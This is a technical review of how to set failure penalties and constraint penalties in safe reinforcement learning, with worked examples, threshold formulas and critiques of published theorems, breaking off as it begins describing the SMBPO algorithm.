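Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. One plan fails immediately with probability 0.1 and is safe from then on. Another always fails, but only after 30 steps. A failure penalty of p lowers the return of the first plan by 0.1p and that of the second by only 0.042p. If the rewards are otherwise equal, the agent chooses the plan that is certain to fail, and raising the penalty increases that plan's advantage. No penalty is therefore large enough if "safe" means minimizing the probability of failure. In this example, the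 agent would choose the first plan if the discount factor were above about 0.926.

If a policy with no risk of failure exists, a large enough penalty makes it better than any given policy that might fail, because its discounted probability of failure is zero and the other policy's is above zero. Kolobov and colleagues, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues, avoid the problem with discounting by leaving it out.

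### When a larger penalty makes the agent too cautious

In a deterministic system, raising the penalty above the threshold doesn't change which safe policy is best. When every policy can fail, each increase in the penalty can change the best policy until the penalty passes the last changeover. Consider three routes, with no discounting:

| Route | Reward | Probability of failure | Best when the penalty is |
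|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 5% | below 250 |
| Middle | 90 | 1% | between 250 and 70,000 |
| Slow | 20 | 0.9% | above 70,000 |

The penalty must exceed 70,000 to minimize the probability of failure. With a penalty that high, the agent gives up 70 units of reward per run to avoid one failure in a thousand runs. If a failure is as bad for the designer as losing 5,000 units of reward, the middle route is worth 40 on average, the slow route −25 and the fast route −150. A designer who sets the penalty at 100,000 as a precaution makes the agent take the slow route instead of the middle one.

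A penalty above the threshold can also stop an agent from doing its task even when the agent can avoid all risk. Suppose each trip by a delivery robot is worth 1 and ends in a collision once in a million trips, while a robot that stays in its dock never collides. The threshold is then 1,000,000. Any larger penalty prevents collisions as intended, but it does so by keeping the robot in its dock, where it makes no deliveries.

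For planning problems with finitely many states, no discounting and possibly unavoidable dead ends, Kolobov and colleagues proved that every optimal policy reaches the goal with the highest possible probability once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold. Their model also lets the agent give up and incur the penalty immediately if it expects trying to cost at least as much. In the three-state example, the agent gives up if the penalty is below 2, takes the risky action between 2 and 4, and takes the safe action above 4.

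They also claim in their theorem that, above the threshold, the optimal policies are exactly those that minimize risk first and then minimize the average cost of the runs that reach the goal. The claim about average cost doesn't hold in general, because the penalized problem also counts costs in runs that end in failure.

Suppose two plans each lead to a good or a bad position with equal probability. Each plan always succeeds from the good position and succeeds 20 per cent of the time from the bad one, so it succeeds 60 per cent of the time overall. Plan A costs 10 in the bad position, plan B costs 4 in the good one, and both otherwise cost nothing. Over all runs, A costs 5 on average and B costs 2, so B is better at every penalty high enough to keep the agent from giving up. But A is better if only successful runs are counted, because it then costs about 1.7 on average, compared with about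 3.3 for B. This does not affect the result about minimizing risk.

Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty, though they say a sufficient value is usually easy to guess from the problem. Their choice of 500 was large enough for all 21 benchmark problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. They also solved the problems without a penalty, by first computing the highest possible probability of success and then looking for the lowest-cost policy among the actions that achieve it. This method requires no guessing but was at least ten times slower.

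### A bound for tasks that can be done without risk

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that needs little information about the task. Its setting is a switch that chooses between an experimental controller and a trusted backup. The switch should use the experimental controller as much as possible without ever letting the system enter an unsafe state.

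For a deterministic system with n states and no negative rewards, they prove that a penalty of r_max/[γⁿ(1 − γ)] is enough. As before, a policy that fails can't revisit a state, so it fails in fewer than n steps. Its rewards are worth at most r_max/(1 − γ), even if it keeps earning after the failure. The discounted penalty is larger, so the policy's return is negative, while a safe policy's return is at least zero. The formula equals the earlier threshold for an agent that keeps earning after it fails, when the delay is n steps and the safe path earns nothing.

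With chance, a policy may fail in only a small fraction of runs. Miller and colleagues therefore divide by the least probability of any path of length n. They write p for this probability, but here it is m to keep it distinct from the penalty. The bound becomes

r_max/[mγⁿ(1 − γ)].

If b is the smallest non-zero probability of any single transition, m is at least bⁿ. For ten states, rewards of up to 1, γ = 0.99 and b = 0.1, the deterministic formula gives about 111, and the formula that allows for chance gives about 1.1 trillion. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a reward of 1 to a number that large doesn't change it, so ordinary rewards could be lost to rounding. Miller and colleagues mention choosing a suitable number format as one reason to want an explicit formula.

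Their experiments used much smaller penalties. They trained switches for simulated vehicles that follow a leader, and replaced n with the maximum length of a run, which was 150 or 400 steps. With γ = 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, the deterministic formula gives a penalty of about 424 for 150 steps and 1,485 for 400. The trained switches caused no safety violations in the tested scenarios.

The bound applies only if some policy has no chance of failing. If every policy can fail, they all have negative returns at this penalty. The designer can then tell that failure is unavoidable, but the optimal policy may not be the least risky one. For example, suppose a task has three states and γ = 0.9, and the agent must choose between an action that fails with probability 0.5 and one that fails with probability 0.5001 but earns 1 more in reward. The bound is about 110, but the penalty would have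 to be about 11,000 to make the safer action optimal, because the required penalty depends on the 0.0001 difference between the two probabilities.

### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues study tasks in which failure may be unavoidable. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of failure, and they define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes optimal policies safe, whatever the other rewards are.

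Their 2023 paper, *ROSARL*, gives a formula for this penalty that depends on two properties of the environment:

- The diameter, D, is the longest time a run can be expected to last, from any starting state and under any policy that is sure to end it eventually.
- The controllability, C, is the smallest difference that the choice of policy makes to the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

If the task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the formula is

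(R_max − R_min) × D/C.

This is the rule g/(q₁ − q₀) with the worst possible value for each part. The risky policy gains at most the full range of rewards at every step of the longest run, and it raises the probability of failure by at least C. A penalty above this value is therefore enough for any rewards in the range. Here, the penalty replaces the ordinary reward for entering the unsafe state instead of being subtracted from it.

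The chain-walk example from the same paper is the small problem described at the start, with a goal two moves away and an unsafe state one move away. The diameter is 2, and the controllability is 1 because the agent can choose between certain success and certain failure. Each move has a reward of −1 and the reward after a run ends is 0, so the range of rewards is 1. The formula gives 2, which is the exact threshold. The range must include the reward of 0 after a run ends, because a range taken from the moves alone would be zero and the formula would wrongly imply that no penalty was needed.

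Suppose the first move goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. The agent ends in the unsafe state with probability 0.25 if it aims for the goal and 0.75 if it aims for the unsafe state, so C falls to 0.5. D falls to 1.75, because some runs aimed at the goal end after one move. The formula then gives 3.5, or 8 if the first move goes wrong 40 per cent of the time.

The true threshold stays at 2 in both cases. Aiming for the unsafe state saves a move only in the runs where it changes the outcome, so the advantage shrinks in the same proportion as the difference in risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues concluded from a grid-world experiment that more randomness requires a larger penalty. In the chain-walk, their formula does give a larger penalty as randomness increases, but the true threshold doesn't change. On the route past the lava, the true threshold falls as slips become more common.

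### Testing the theorem

The theorem in the 2023 paper has two parts. According to the first, any penalty larger than the formula's value makes optimal policies safe for every reward function in the range. According to the second, any smaller penalty makes them unsafe for every reward function, which would make the formula exact.

A task with one state refutes the second part. The agent chooses between a safe action that earns 1 and an unsafe action that incurs the penalty, and either one ends the run. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and D and C are both 1, so the formula gives a threshold of 1. The theorem therefore implies that the optimal policy is unsafe at a penalty of 0.5. But the safe action earns 1 and the unsafe one earns −0.5, so the optimal policy is safe, as it would be with no penalty.

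The second part is still wrong if "every reward function" is changed to "some reward function". The safe action in this task earns at least 0 under any reward function in the range, so any positive penalty is enough. The formula gives 1 because it allows for an agent that earns the maximum reward before failing, but in this task the agent has no time to earn anything before it fails.

When calculating controllability, C, the designer has to leave out pairs of policies that are equally safe. Suppose two corridors lead to the goal and neither has any risk. The policies that use them have the same probability of failure, so if C is the smallest difference in failure probability between any two policies, it is zero. The formula then gives an infinite penalty in a task that may need none.

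Randomized policies cause the same problem, because a policy that takes a risky action once in a million visits is only slightly less safe than one that never takes it. Considering only deterministic policies fixes this when the decision problem is finite. With these changes and a range that includes zero, the first part of the theorem holds, so the formula is a sufficient bound.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues later withdrew the claim that it is exact. In a 2024 poster, they say only that the Minmax penalty lies between a lower and an upper bound based on the diameter and controllability. They add that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as problems grow. Checking every policy is impractical. A grid with 20 squares and four possible moves has about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies, and finding the smallest difference in risk by brute force would mean comparing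 them in pairs.

In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, the most recent version of the work, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm that sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. They do not claim an exact bound in the abstract.

### A cut-off for acceptable risk

Thomas and colleagues outline another approach in an appendix, where they extend their deterministic bound to systems with chance. They want the agent to take only actions whose risk is below a chosen cut-off, here called ρ, rather than to minimize risk. An action's risk is the probability that the agent eventually fails if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.

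They also assume that the risky actions lead to failure fairly quickly. After any action at or above the cut-off, the agent fails within H steps with probability at least q, whatever it does next. The proof then compares the best case for a risky action with the worst case for an acceptable one:

1. After a risky action, the agent fails within H steps with probability q, having earned r_max until then. Otherwise it earns r_max forever.
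2. After an acceptable action, the agent fails immediately with probability ρ. Otherwise it earns r_min forever.

The penalty is C at every step after failure, where C no longer stands for controllability. The acceptable action is better if

C > [r_max(1 − qγᴴ) − (1 − ρ)r_min]/(qγᴴ − ρ),

provided that the denominator is positive, so qγᴴ has to be greater than ρ. But the appendix also remarks that q can't be greater than ρ. Since γᴴ is below 1, the denominator is then negative for any cut-off above zero. The proof's inequality has no solution with a penalty of zero or more, unless every reward is negative.

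Setting ρ = 0 and q = 1 turns the formula into the deterministic one, but these values break the rule that q can't exceed ρ. Setting the cut-off ρ to zero also classifies every action as risky, including those that never lead to failure.

A designer could easily overlook the problem, because the appendix gives a second expression for C and recommends a value above both expressions and zero. If ρ and q are both 0.1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the first expression is about −95 and the second is 1.24. The recommended penalty is then just above 1.24 per step, or about 124 as a one-off, which looks reasonable.

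When failure depends on chance, a large penalty doesn't always make a risky action suboptimal. Suppose an acceptable action fails immediately with a probability just under 0.1 and otherwise earns nothing. A risky action earns 1 per step and fails after ten steps with probability 0.1. If it doesn't fail, it keeps earning 1 per step forever. At a penalty of 124, the acceptable action is worth about −12 and the risky one about 80. Increasing the penalty widens the difference, because a penalty of p lowers the value of the acceptable action by almost 0.1p and that of the risky one by about 0.09p.

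The two actions are almost equally dangerous, so the agent's choice between them does little harm. But a cut-off can separate actions whose risks are arbitrarily close, and the denominator of the rule g/(q₁ − q₀) is then close to zero.

The bound can still be used if there is a gap in risk between acceptable and risky actions. The limit q ≤ ρ applies only if some action's risk is at or very near the cut-off. Suppose instead that every acceptable action has a risk of at most ρ, while every risky action leads to failure within H steps with a much higher probability q. The formula is then valid as long as qγᴴ > ρ. The table gives the required one-off penalty for ρ = 0.01, with the same rewards, discount factor and delay as before.

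| Probability of failure within ten steps after a risky action (q) | Sufficient one-off penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 279 |
| 0.05 | 2,711 |
| 0.02 | 12,141 |
| 0.011 | the formula gives none |

The deterministic bound for the same rewards and delay is about 10.6. Even at q = 0.3, the penalty must be far larger, because an agent that takes a risky action has up to a 70 per cent chance of surviving the first ten steps and may then earn the maximum reward forever.

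A longer delay requires a wider gap. At γ = 0.99, risky actions must be at least 1.1 times as likely to cause failure as acceptable ones if H is 10, and 2.7 times as likely if H is 100. At γ = 0.9 and H = 20, the factor is 8.2.

Even with a wide gap, the guarantee applies to single actions, not whole runs. An action counts as acceptable if the agent could behave safely afterward, even if it then doesn't. Suppose an agent earns 1 each time it takes an action with a 0.1 per cent chance of immediate failure, and it can stop at any time without further risk or reward. Each use is well within the 1 per cent limit. At a penalty of 280, which is enough for q = 0.3, the agent does best by repeating the action forever. It is then certain to fail eventually, and has a 63 per cent chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

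## Exact penalties when a limited amount of cost is allowed

A designer who can accept some failures can set a budget d for them and look for the policy π with the highest expected return R(π) among those whose expected cumulative cost C(π) is at most d. If each failure costs 1, nothing else has a cost, and there is no discounting, C(π) is the probability of failure.

A penalty can stand in for the budget in two ways. A linear penalty subtracts λ for every unit of cost, so the agent maximizes

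R(π) − λC(π).

A hinge penalty subtracts κ for every unit of cost above the budget and nothing for cost below it, so the agent maximizes

R(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d).

If each failure costs 1, the linear penalty is the same as the failure penalty p, and a simulator can subtract it whenever the agent fails. A simulator can't apply the hinge penalty at each failure, because that penalty depends on whether the policy's average cost is above the budget. The training algorithm has to estimate the average from many runs, then apply a linear penalty of size κ while the estimate is above the budget and no penalty while it is below.

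Applying the hinge to each run separately would be stricter than applying it to the average cost. A policy that fails in 2 per cent of runs just meets a budget of 0.02, so the hinge penalty on its average cost is zero. But each failed run has a cost of 1, 0.98 above the budget, so a hinge applied run by run would subtract 0.0196κ on average.

### Why the best policy may be random

In the earlier choice between three routes, the fast one earns 100 with a 5 per cent risk of failure, the middle one 90 with a 1 per cent risk, and the slow one 20 with a 0.9 per cent risk. If the agent may fail in at most 2 per cent of runs, it can't always take the fast route, but it can take the fast route in a quarter of runs and the middle route in the rest. It then fails in exactly 2 per cent of runs and earns 92.5 on average, compared with 90 from the middle route alone.

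No linear penalty makes this mixture the only optimal policy. If λ is below 250, the agent always takes the fast route, and if λ is slightly above 250, it always takes the middle one. At exactly 250, both routes are worth 87.5 after the penalty, so every mixture of them is equally good. That includes always taking the fast route, which fails two and a half times as often as the budget allows.

A hinge penalty with κ = 300 does make the mixture the only optimal policy. Suppose the agent moves one run in a hundred from the middle route to the fast one. This adds 0.1 to the average reward and 0.0004 to the probability of failure. While the agent is within the budget, the extra risk carries no penalty, so the move is worthwhile. Once it has used up the budget, the extra risk carries a penalty of 300 × 0.0004 = 0.12, which is more than the reward gained.

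The changeover value of 250 is the Lagrange multiplier λ*, the rate at which the best achievable return rises when the designer loosens the budget. For example, raising the budget from 2 to 3 per cent lets the agent take the fast route half the time, which raises the return from 92.5 to 95. The return therefore rises by 2.5 for an extra 0.01 of cost, or 250 per unit.

| Budget | Best policy | Return | Lagrange multiplier |
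|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | always fast | 100 | 0 |
| 2% | fast 25%, middle 75% | 92.5 | 250 |
| 1% | always middle | 90 | 250 to 70,000 |
| 0.95% | middle 50%, slow 50% | 55 | 70,000 |

The budget of 1 per cent is a special case because it equals the middle route's risk. Loosening it slightly raises the return at a rate of 250, while tightening it lowers the return at a rate of 70,000. Both rates and every value between them are valid multipliers. Any linear penalty strictly between the two rates makes the middle route the only optimal choice. A linear penalty can therefore enforce a budget exactly if the budget matches the risk of a policy that needs no random choice.

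### Why a hinge penalty above the multiplier is exact

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that the hinge penalty is exact for every κ above λ*. Their theorem requires the return to be concave, meaning that a mixture of two policies has a return at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of their returns. It also requires the cost to be convex, meaning that the mixture has a cost no higher than the corresponding weighted average of their costs. Finally, it requires Slater's condition, which is that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget.

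The proof uses the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

which subtracts λ for each unit above the budget and adds λ for each unit below it. Let π* be an optimal policy for the constrained problem. Under the theorem's conditions, π* also maximizes L(π, λ*) over all policies, including those that exceed the budget. In addition, either π* uses the whole budget or λ* is zero, so L(π*, λ*) is simply R(π*).

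Now take any policy π that exceeds the budget, and suppose κ is greater than λ*.

1. Its penalized return is R(π) − κ(C(π) − d). Since C(π) − d is positive, replacing κ with the smaller λ* gives a strictly larger number, L(π, λ*).
2. L(π, λ*) is at most L(π*, λ*), because π* maximizes the Lagrangian.
3. L(π*, λ*) equals R(π*), which is also the penalized return of π*, because π* stays within the budget.

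Every policy that exceeds the budget is therefore strictly worse than π*. Policies within the budget receive no penalty, so the best of them are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. If there are several budgets, each has its own hinge and multiplier, and κ must exceed the largest multiplier.

Raising κ further doesn't change the optimal policies, whereas a linear penalty that is too large can push the agent from the middle route to the slow one. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) warn that penalty methods need careful tuning and often large factors, and otherwise produce either persistent violations or overly cautious policies. A κ below the multiplier can explain the violations. But a large κ doesn't make the optimal policy more cautious, so excess caution under a hinge penalty must come from training.

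### From randomized policies to neural networks

The theorem covers the set of all randomized policies in a finite problem, although this is not obvious from the policies themselves, because cost is not proportional to the probability of taking a risky action. Suppose that a risky action costs 1 and ends the run, and that γ is 0.9. An agent that takes the action immediately has a cost of 1. An agent that takes it with probability 0.1 at every step has an expected discounted cost of 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.53, which is more than half as much.

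The relationship becomes linear if policies are described by their state-action frequencies. The frequency x(s, a) is the average number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. A policy's return and cost are then

R = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and C = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a),

where r and c are the reward and cost of each action. The possible frequencies only have to satisfy linear equations that balance arrivals at each state against departures from it. An average of two valid sets of frequencies is therefore also valid, and some randomized policy produces it. That policy chooses each action with a probability equal to its frequency divided by the total frequency of its state. Linear functions are both concave and convex, so the theorem applies whenever some policy has a cost below the budget.

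A neural network may be unable to produce some of these frequencies. As an extreme case, suppose a network can only choose the same route every time. With a budget of 2 per cent, its best route within the budget is the middle one, worth 90. At κ = 300, the fast route is worth more, at 100 − 300 × 0.03 = 91. This penalty would be large enough if the agent could mix routes, because it is above λ* = 250, but for this network κ has to exceed about 333. With a budget of 4.9 per cent, κ would have to exceed 10,000, because the fast route would be only 0.1 percentage points over the budget.

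Real networks can usually randomize, but they may have to treat many similar states alike, so averaging two of their policies can require a policy they can't represent. Milosevic and colleagues note that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable policies is typically curved and not convex, which can trap training at a poor local optimum near the boundary. Their algorithm, C3PO, applies a hinge penalty at each update and is designed to let the policy use only a small fraction of the remaining budget in each one. The theorem therefore applies to the choice among candidates for a single update and doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be optimal.

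C3PO was trained with κ = 30 on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. The final average cost was below the limit on six tasks, but it was 37.9 and 53.4 on the other two. An exact penalty formula therefore doesn't by itself keep a trained network within its cost limit. These results don't contradict the theorem, since the multipliers for these tasks are unknown and training may not have found the best policy.

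### How large the multiplier can be

A designer who doesn't know λ* can bound it from above. Suppose some policy π̄ has a cost at least ξ below the budget. The amount ξ is its slack. Since π* maximizes the Lagrangian,

R(π̄) + λ*ξ ≤ L(π̄, λ*) ≤ R(π*),

and therefore

λ* ≤ [R(π*) − R(π̄)]/ξ.

Any κ above the right-hand side is large enough. The numerator is the reward the agent gives up by following the policy with slack instead of the best policy within the budget. The multiplier and the bound both scale with the rewards, as the penalty threshold does. Tightening the budget shrinks the slack and tends to raise the bound.

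For the three routes with a budget of 2 per cent, the middle route has a slack of 0.01 and earns 2.5 less than the best mixture. The bound is therefore 2.5/0.01 = 250, which is the exact multiplier. The slow route has a slack of 0.011 and a loss of 72.5, so using it gives a much weaker bound of about 6,600. If the designer knows only that returns lie between 0 and 100 and that some policy fails at most 1 per cent of the time, the bound is 100/0.01 = 10,000, which is 40 times as large as necessary.

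The multiplier itself can grow as the budget shrinks. The robot that chose its own speed v earned 10v and fell with probability v². With a budget of d, its best speed is √d and its best return is 10√d, so the multiplier λ* is 5/√d. A budget of 1 per cent gives a multiplier of 50, and a budget of 0.01 per cent gives 500. Standing still earns nothing and has a slack of d, so comparing it with the best speed gives a bound of 10/√d, twice the true value.

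### When the budget leaves no slack

If the budget equals the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, no policy has slack, so the bound would require dividing by zero. The penalty threshold can still be finite. In the three-route example, only the slow route meets a budget of 0.9 per cent, and it is the only optimal choice for any κ above 70,000, the changeover found earlier.

This works because a problem with finitely many states and actions is a linear program, in which the return, the cost and the restrictions on the frequencies are all linear. A graph of the best achievable return against the budget therefore consists of finitely many straight segments. Even the segment that starts at the lowest possible cost has a finite slope, and κ only has to be above that slope. For the robot that chooses its speed, the graph is the curve 10√d, which becomes infinitely steep as the budget d approaches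 zero, so no finite penalty could stop that robot from moving.

When the budget is zero, the hinge and linear penalties are identical, because costs can't be negative and so max(0, C(π)) = C(π). Suppose the agent with three routes can also stay at home, where it earns nothing and never fails. Under a zero budget, it has to stay at home. For this to be optimal, the penalty must exceed 100/0.05 = 2,000 to rule out the fast route, 90/0.01 = 9,000 to rule out the middle route and 20/0.009 ≈ 2,222 to rule out the slow one. The threshold is therefore 9,000, even though there is no slack.

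In a deterministic system, setting the failure budget to zero gives the same threshold that earlier sections derived for never failing. Massiani and colleagues explain that this case doesn't need random choices, because the constraint applies to every trajectory rather than to their average. The agent can't make up for an occasional failure by being safer the rest of the time.

### A tie at exactly the multiplier

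Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show why linear penalties fail when the budget is above zero. The agent effectively chooses once between a safe action that earns nothing and an unsafe action that earns a reward and leads to failure. If it takes the unsafe action with probability θ, its discounted return and discounted cost are both γθ. With γ = 0.1 and a budget of 0.01, the best policy within the budget has θ = 0.1.

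The linear penalty gives a penalized return of 0.1θ(1 − λ). This is highest at θ = 1 if λ is below 1 and at θ = 0 if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, it is zero for every θ. The table compares these results with those for the hinge penalty.

| Penalty | Value at θ = 0 | Value at θ = 0.1 | Value at θ = 1 | Optimal θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
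| Linear, λ = 2 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Hinge, κ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 1 |
| Hinge, κ = 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | anything from 0.1 to 1 |
| Hinge, κ = 2 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.1 |

The multiplier is 1, because loosening the budget by a small amount raises both the cost and the return by that amount. (Massiani and colleagues give a critical penalty of 10 because they discount the penalty by one more step.)

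The constrained problem and the linear penalty at λ = 1 have the same optimal value once the constant λd is added back. This property, called strong duality, ensures that θ = 0.1 is among the optimal choices for the penalized problem, but it doesn't exclude the others. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are unsuitable when the designer allows some risk. Their argument holds for a penalty on each failure, but a hinge penalty with κ = 2 selects the right policy in their example.

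The row for κ = 1 shows that κ must be strictly greater than the multiplier. Above the budget, each extra unit of cost brings one unit of return and one unit of penalty, so the agent is indifferent between θ = 0.1 and θ = 1, where the cost is ten times the budget.

This contradicts a theorem by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, P3O, also uses a hinge penalty, and they claim that the penalized and constrained problems have the same set of solutions if κ is at least the largest multiplier. In their proof, they suppose that a policy over the budget is optimal for the penalized problem, then show that the constrained solution is at least as good. This is not a contradiction, as they claim, because the two policies could be equally good, as they are in the example. If κ is strictly greater than the largest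 multiplier, the constrained solution is strictly better and the proof holds.

Milosevic and colleagues make the same mistake in their main text, where they allow equality, but the theorem in their appendix requires strict inequality. When equality holds, the constrained solution is still optimal for the penalized problem, and every optimal policy of the penalized problem that stays within the budget also solves the constrained problem. The main text is wrong only in ruling out the possibility that policies over the budget are also optimal for the penalized problem.

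A designer is unlikely to set the penalty exactly equal to the multiplier, so the difference between "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" seldom matters. But the optimal policy can change abruptly near the multiplier. In the example, κ = 0.99 makes it optimal to fail with certainty, while κ = 1.01 makes the agent stay within the budget.

The proof of P3O's theorem has a more serious gap for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues write the problem in terms of the network's parameters and assume that the constrained solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. These conditions imply that small changes to the parameters have no first-order effect on the Lagrangian. The proof then treats the solution as the best point of the Lagrangian over all parameters. This is valid for convex problems, but in a neural network, other parameters may give a better value of the Lagrangian.

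P3O kept average costs close to the limit in two simulated tasks with one constraint each. A four-legged robot's average cost was 46.2 with a limit of 50, and the average cost on a gathering task was 0.51 with a limit of 0.5. This fits the theory because the hinge penalizes only cost above the limit, which gives the agent no reason to stay below it.

### Why quadratic penalties are exact only in the limit

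Some designers square the excess cost, so the agent maximizes

R(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d)².

Squaring the hinge penalty removes the corner at the budget, where the slope suddenly changes, but the hinge is exact because of that corner. Just over the budget, the hinge penalty is proportional to the excess, while the squared penalty is much smaller. With the squared penalty, the agent can therefore always gain by exceeding the budget slightly if extra cost brings extra return.

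Suppose the return rises at a constant rate of λ* per unit of cost around the budget. If the excess is e, the agent gains λ*e and receives a penalty of κe². The difference is largest when

e = λ*/(2κ).

Doubling κ halves the excess over the budget, but no finite κ removes it. In the example with γ = 0.1, the budget allows the unsafe action with probability at most 0.1, but the optimal probability is 0.6 at κ = 10, 0.15 at κ = 100 and 0.105 at κ = 1,000.

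A logarithmic barrier has the opposite error: it keeps the agent within the budget but leaves some of it unused. It adds μ log(d − C(π)) to the return, a term that falls without limit as the cost C(π) approaches the budget d. In the same example, the optimal cost is 0.01 − μ when μ is less than 0.01, so the unused amount is μ and disappears only as μ approaches zero. The barrier is also undefined for a policy that starts over the budget.

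Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, combine linear and quadratic penalties. They argue that a linear penalty is too weak to correct severe violations quickly. For a normalized excess x, their penalty is proportional to

αx + (1 − α)x².

They use only the linear term when x is at most 0.5, equal shares of both terms when it is between 0.5 and 1, and only the quadratic term when it is above 1. These cut-offs come from comparing x with x². The quadratic term becomes steeper than the linear term at 0.5 and larger at 1, so between those points the linear term is larger but the quadratic term is steeper.

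Gao and colleagues prove that the combined penalty reaches the constrained solution as its weight grows without limit, and that the purely linear version is exact at any finite weight greater than the largest multiplier. If α is fixed, however, any positive value is enough for exactness, provided that the theorem's other conditions hold. The quadratic part only adds to the penalty for violations, so the total penalty is at least κα times the excess. Every policy over the budget is therefore suboptimal once κα is greater than λ*.

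The training objective replaces the hinge with log(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve that is positive even below the budget. This changes the optimum again. If the penalty is linear in that curve and the return rises by λ* per unit of x, the penalty enforces the budget exactly only when κ is twice λ*. With a larger κ the agent stops below the budget, and with a smaller κ it goes over.

Belouadah and colleagues keep the quadratic penalty but add an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. The quadratic term has zero slope at the budget, so the multiplier supplies the slope needed there, and the quadratic weight can stay finite. They prove that the combined problem has the same Karush–Kuhn–Tucker solutions as the original.

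In the example with γ = 0.1, setting the multiplier to 1 and adding any quadratic penalty makes every θ from 0 to 0.1 optimal and every higher θ suboptimal. The penalty breaks the ties above the budget but not those within it, so the algorithm has to adjust the multiplier during training to find θ = 0.1, which uses the whole budget.

### A fixed penalty that limits the violation

A designer who can tolerate a small excess over the limit can use a simpler bound. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) derives one for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. One model scores each response for helpfulness, and another scores it for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model must maximize average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness at or below the limit, d.

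They use a hinge penalty with a fixed weight, which they write as λ. Their theorem says that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if

λ ≥ R_max/ε,

where every helpfulness score lies between −R_max and R_max. The proof supposes that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by more than ε. Its penalized return is then less than R_max − λε, which is at most zero. But the best policy within the limit receives no penalty, so its penalized return is at least zero and the other policy can't be optimal.

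The last step assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative return, which the theorem's conditions don't guarantee. Suppose R_max is 1 and ε is 0.1, so the formula gives a weight of 10. A model has two possible responses. The first scores −1 for helpfulness and just meets the harmfulness limit, while the second scores 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15. After the penalty, the second response scores 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, which is still better than −1, so the optimal policy exceeds the limit by more than 0.1.

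Doubling the weight to 2R_max/ε fixes this, because the difference between any two average scores is at most 2R_max. More generally, the weight should be at least the range of possible returns divided by ε. If the scores can't be negative, the original formula is correct.

This argument applies to any set of policies that contains at least one within the limit, including the set a particular neural network can produce. It doesn't require return or cost to be linear, concave or convex. For example, with returns between 0 and 100 and a penalty weight of 10,000, the optimal policy for the earlier network that couldn't mix routes can exceed the limit by at most 0.01.

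The designer can also remove the excess by adding a margin. If the penalty uses a limit of d − ε and a weight of at least the range divided by ε, the optimal policy's cost stays at or below d. This method also needs slack, because some available policy must have a cost of at most d − ε. Unlike the exact penalty, it may give up some return because its limit is stricter than necessary.

The guarantee applies to average harmfulness, so a model could meet a limit of 0.1 by giving a completely harmful response one time in ten and harmless responses otherwise. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective doesn't protect against individual harmful responses. During training, they also penalize the model for moving too far from the original model. The theorem doesn't account for this penalty, which would have to be included in the bound's range of returns.

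To limit harm in single responses, they propose generating several candidates and choosing the one with the highest helpfulness after a hinge penalty on each candidate's harmfulness. If at least one candidate is within the limit, a large enough penalty weight ensures that the chosen candidate exceeds the limit by at most ε. The same correction for negative scores applies here, and the guarantee depends on how accurately the model scores harmfulness.

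The experiments used a fixed, moderate weight rather than one calculated from the formula. In one comparison, a weight that varied between 3 and 10 left many responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, above the harmfulness cut-off of 0.5. A fixed weight of 30 brought all the tested responses below the cut-off but made many of them much less helpful. If average helpfulness could vary by 3 points, a weight of 30 would limit the excess to at most 0.1, while a weight of 3 would allow an excess of 1, the entire harmfulness scale.

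## Estimating a sufficient penalty without knowing the dynamics

A designer can use the formulas in the earlier sections only by knowing how long an unavoidable failure can take to happen, or the best safe policy's return from the worst viable state. Both depend on the system's dynamics, which the agent usually has to learn.

Three procedures estimate a penalty during training. Thomas and colleagues use the rewards the agent has observed, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues use its value estimates. In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues first solve easier versions of the task.

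| Procedure | What the designer supplies | What training supplies | One-off penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | A guess, H, at the delay before failure | Lowest and highest reward so far | The bound from the range of rewards |
| Nangue Tasse and colleagues | Only a way to recognize unsafe states | Lowest and highest state value so far | Highest value minus lowest value |
| Ni and colleagues | Success reward α and time limit t_max | Shortest time to the goal, t_c | Just above αγ^(t_c − t_max) |

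### Observed rewards and an assumed delay

The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues is called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, or SMBPO. It starts with some data from random actions and then repeats these steps:

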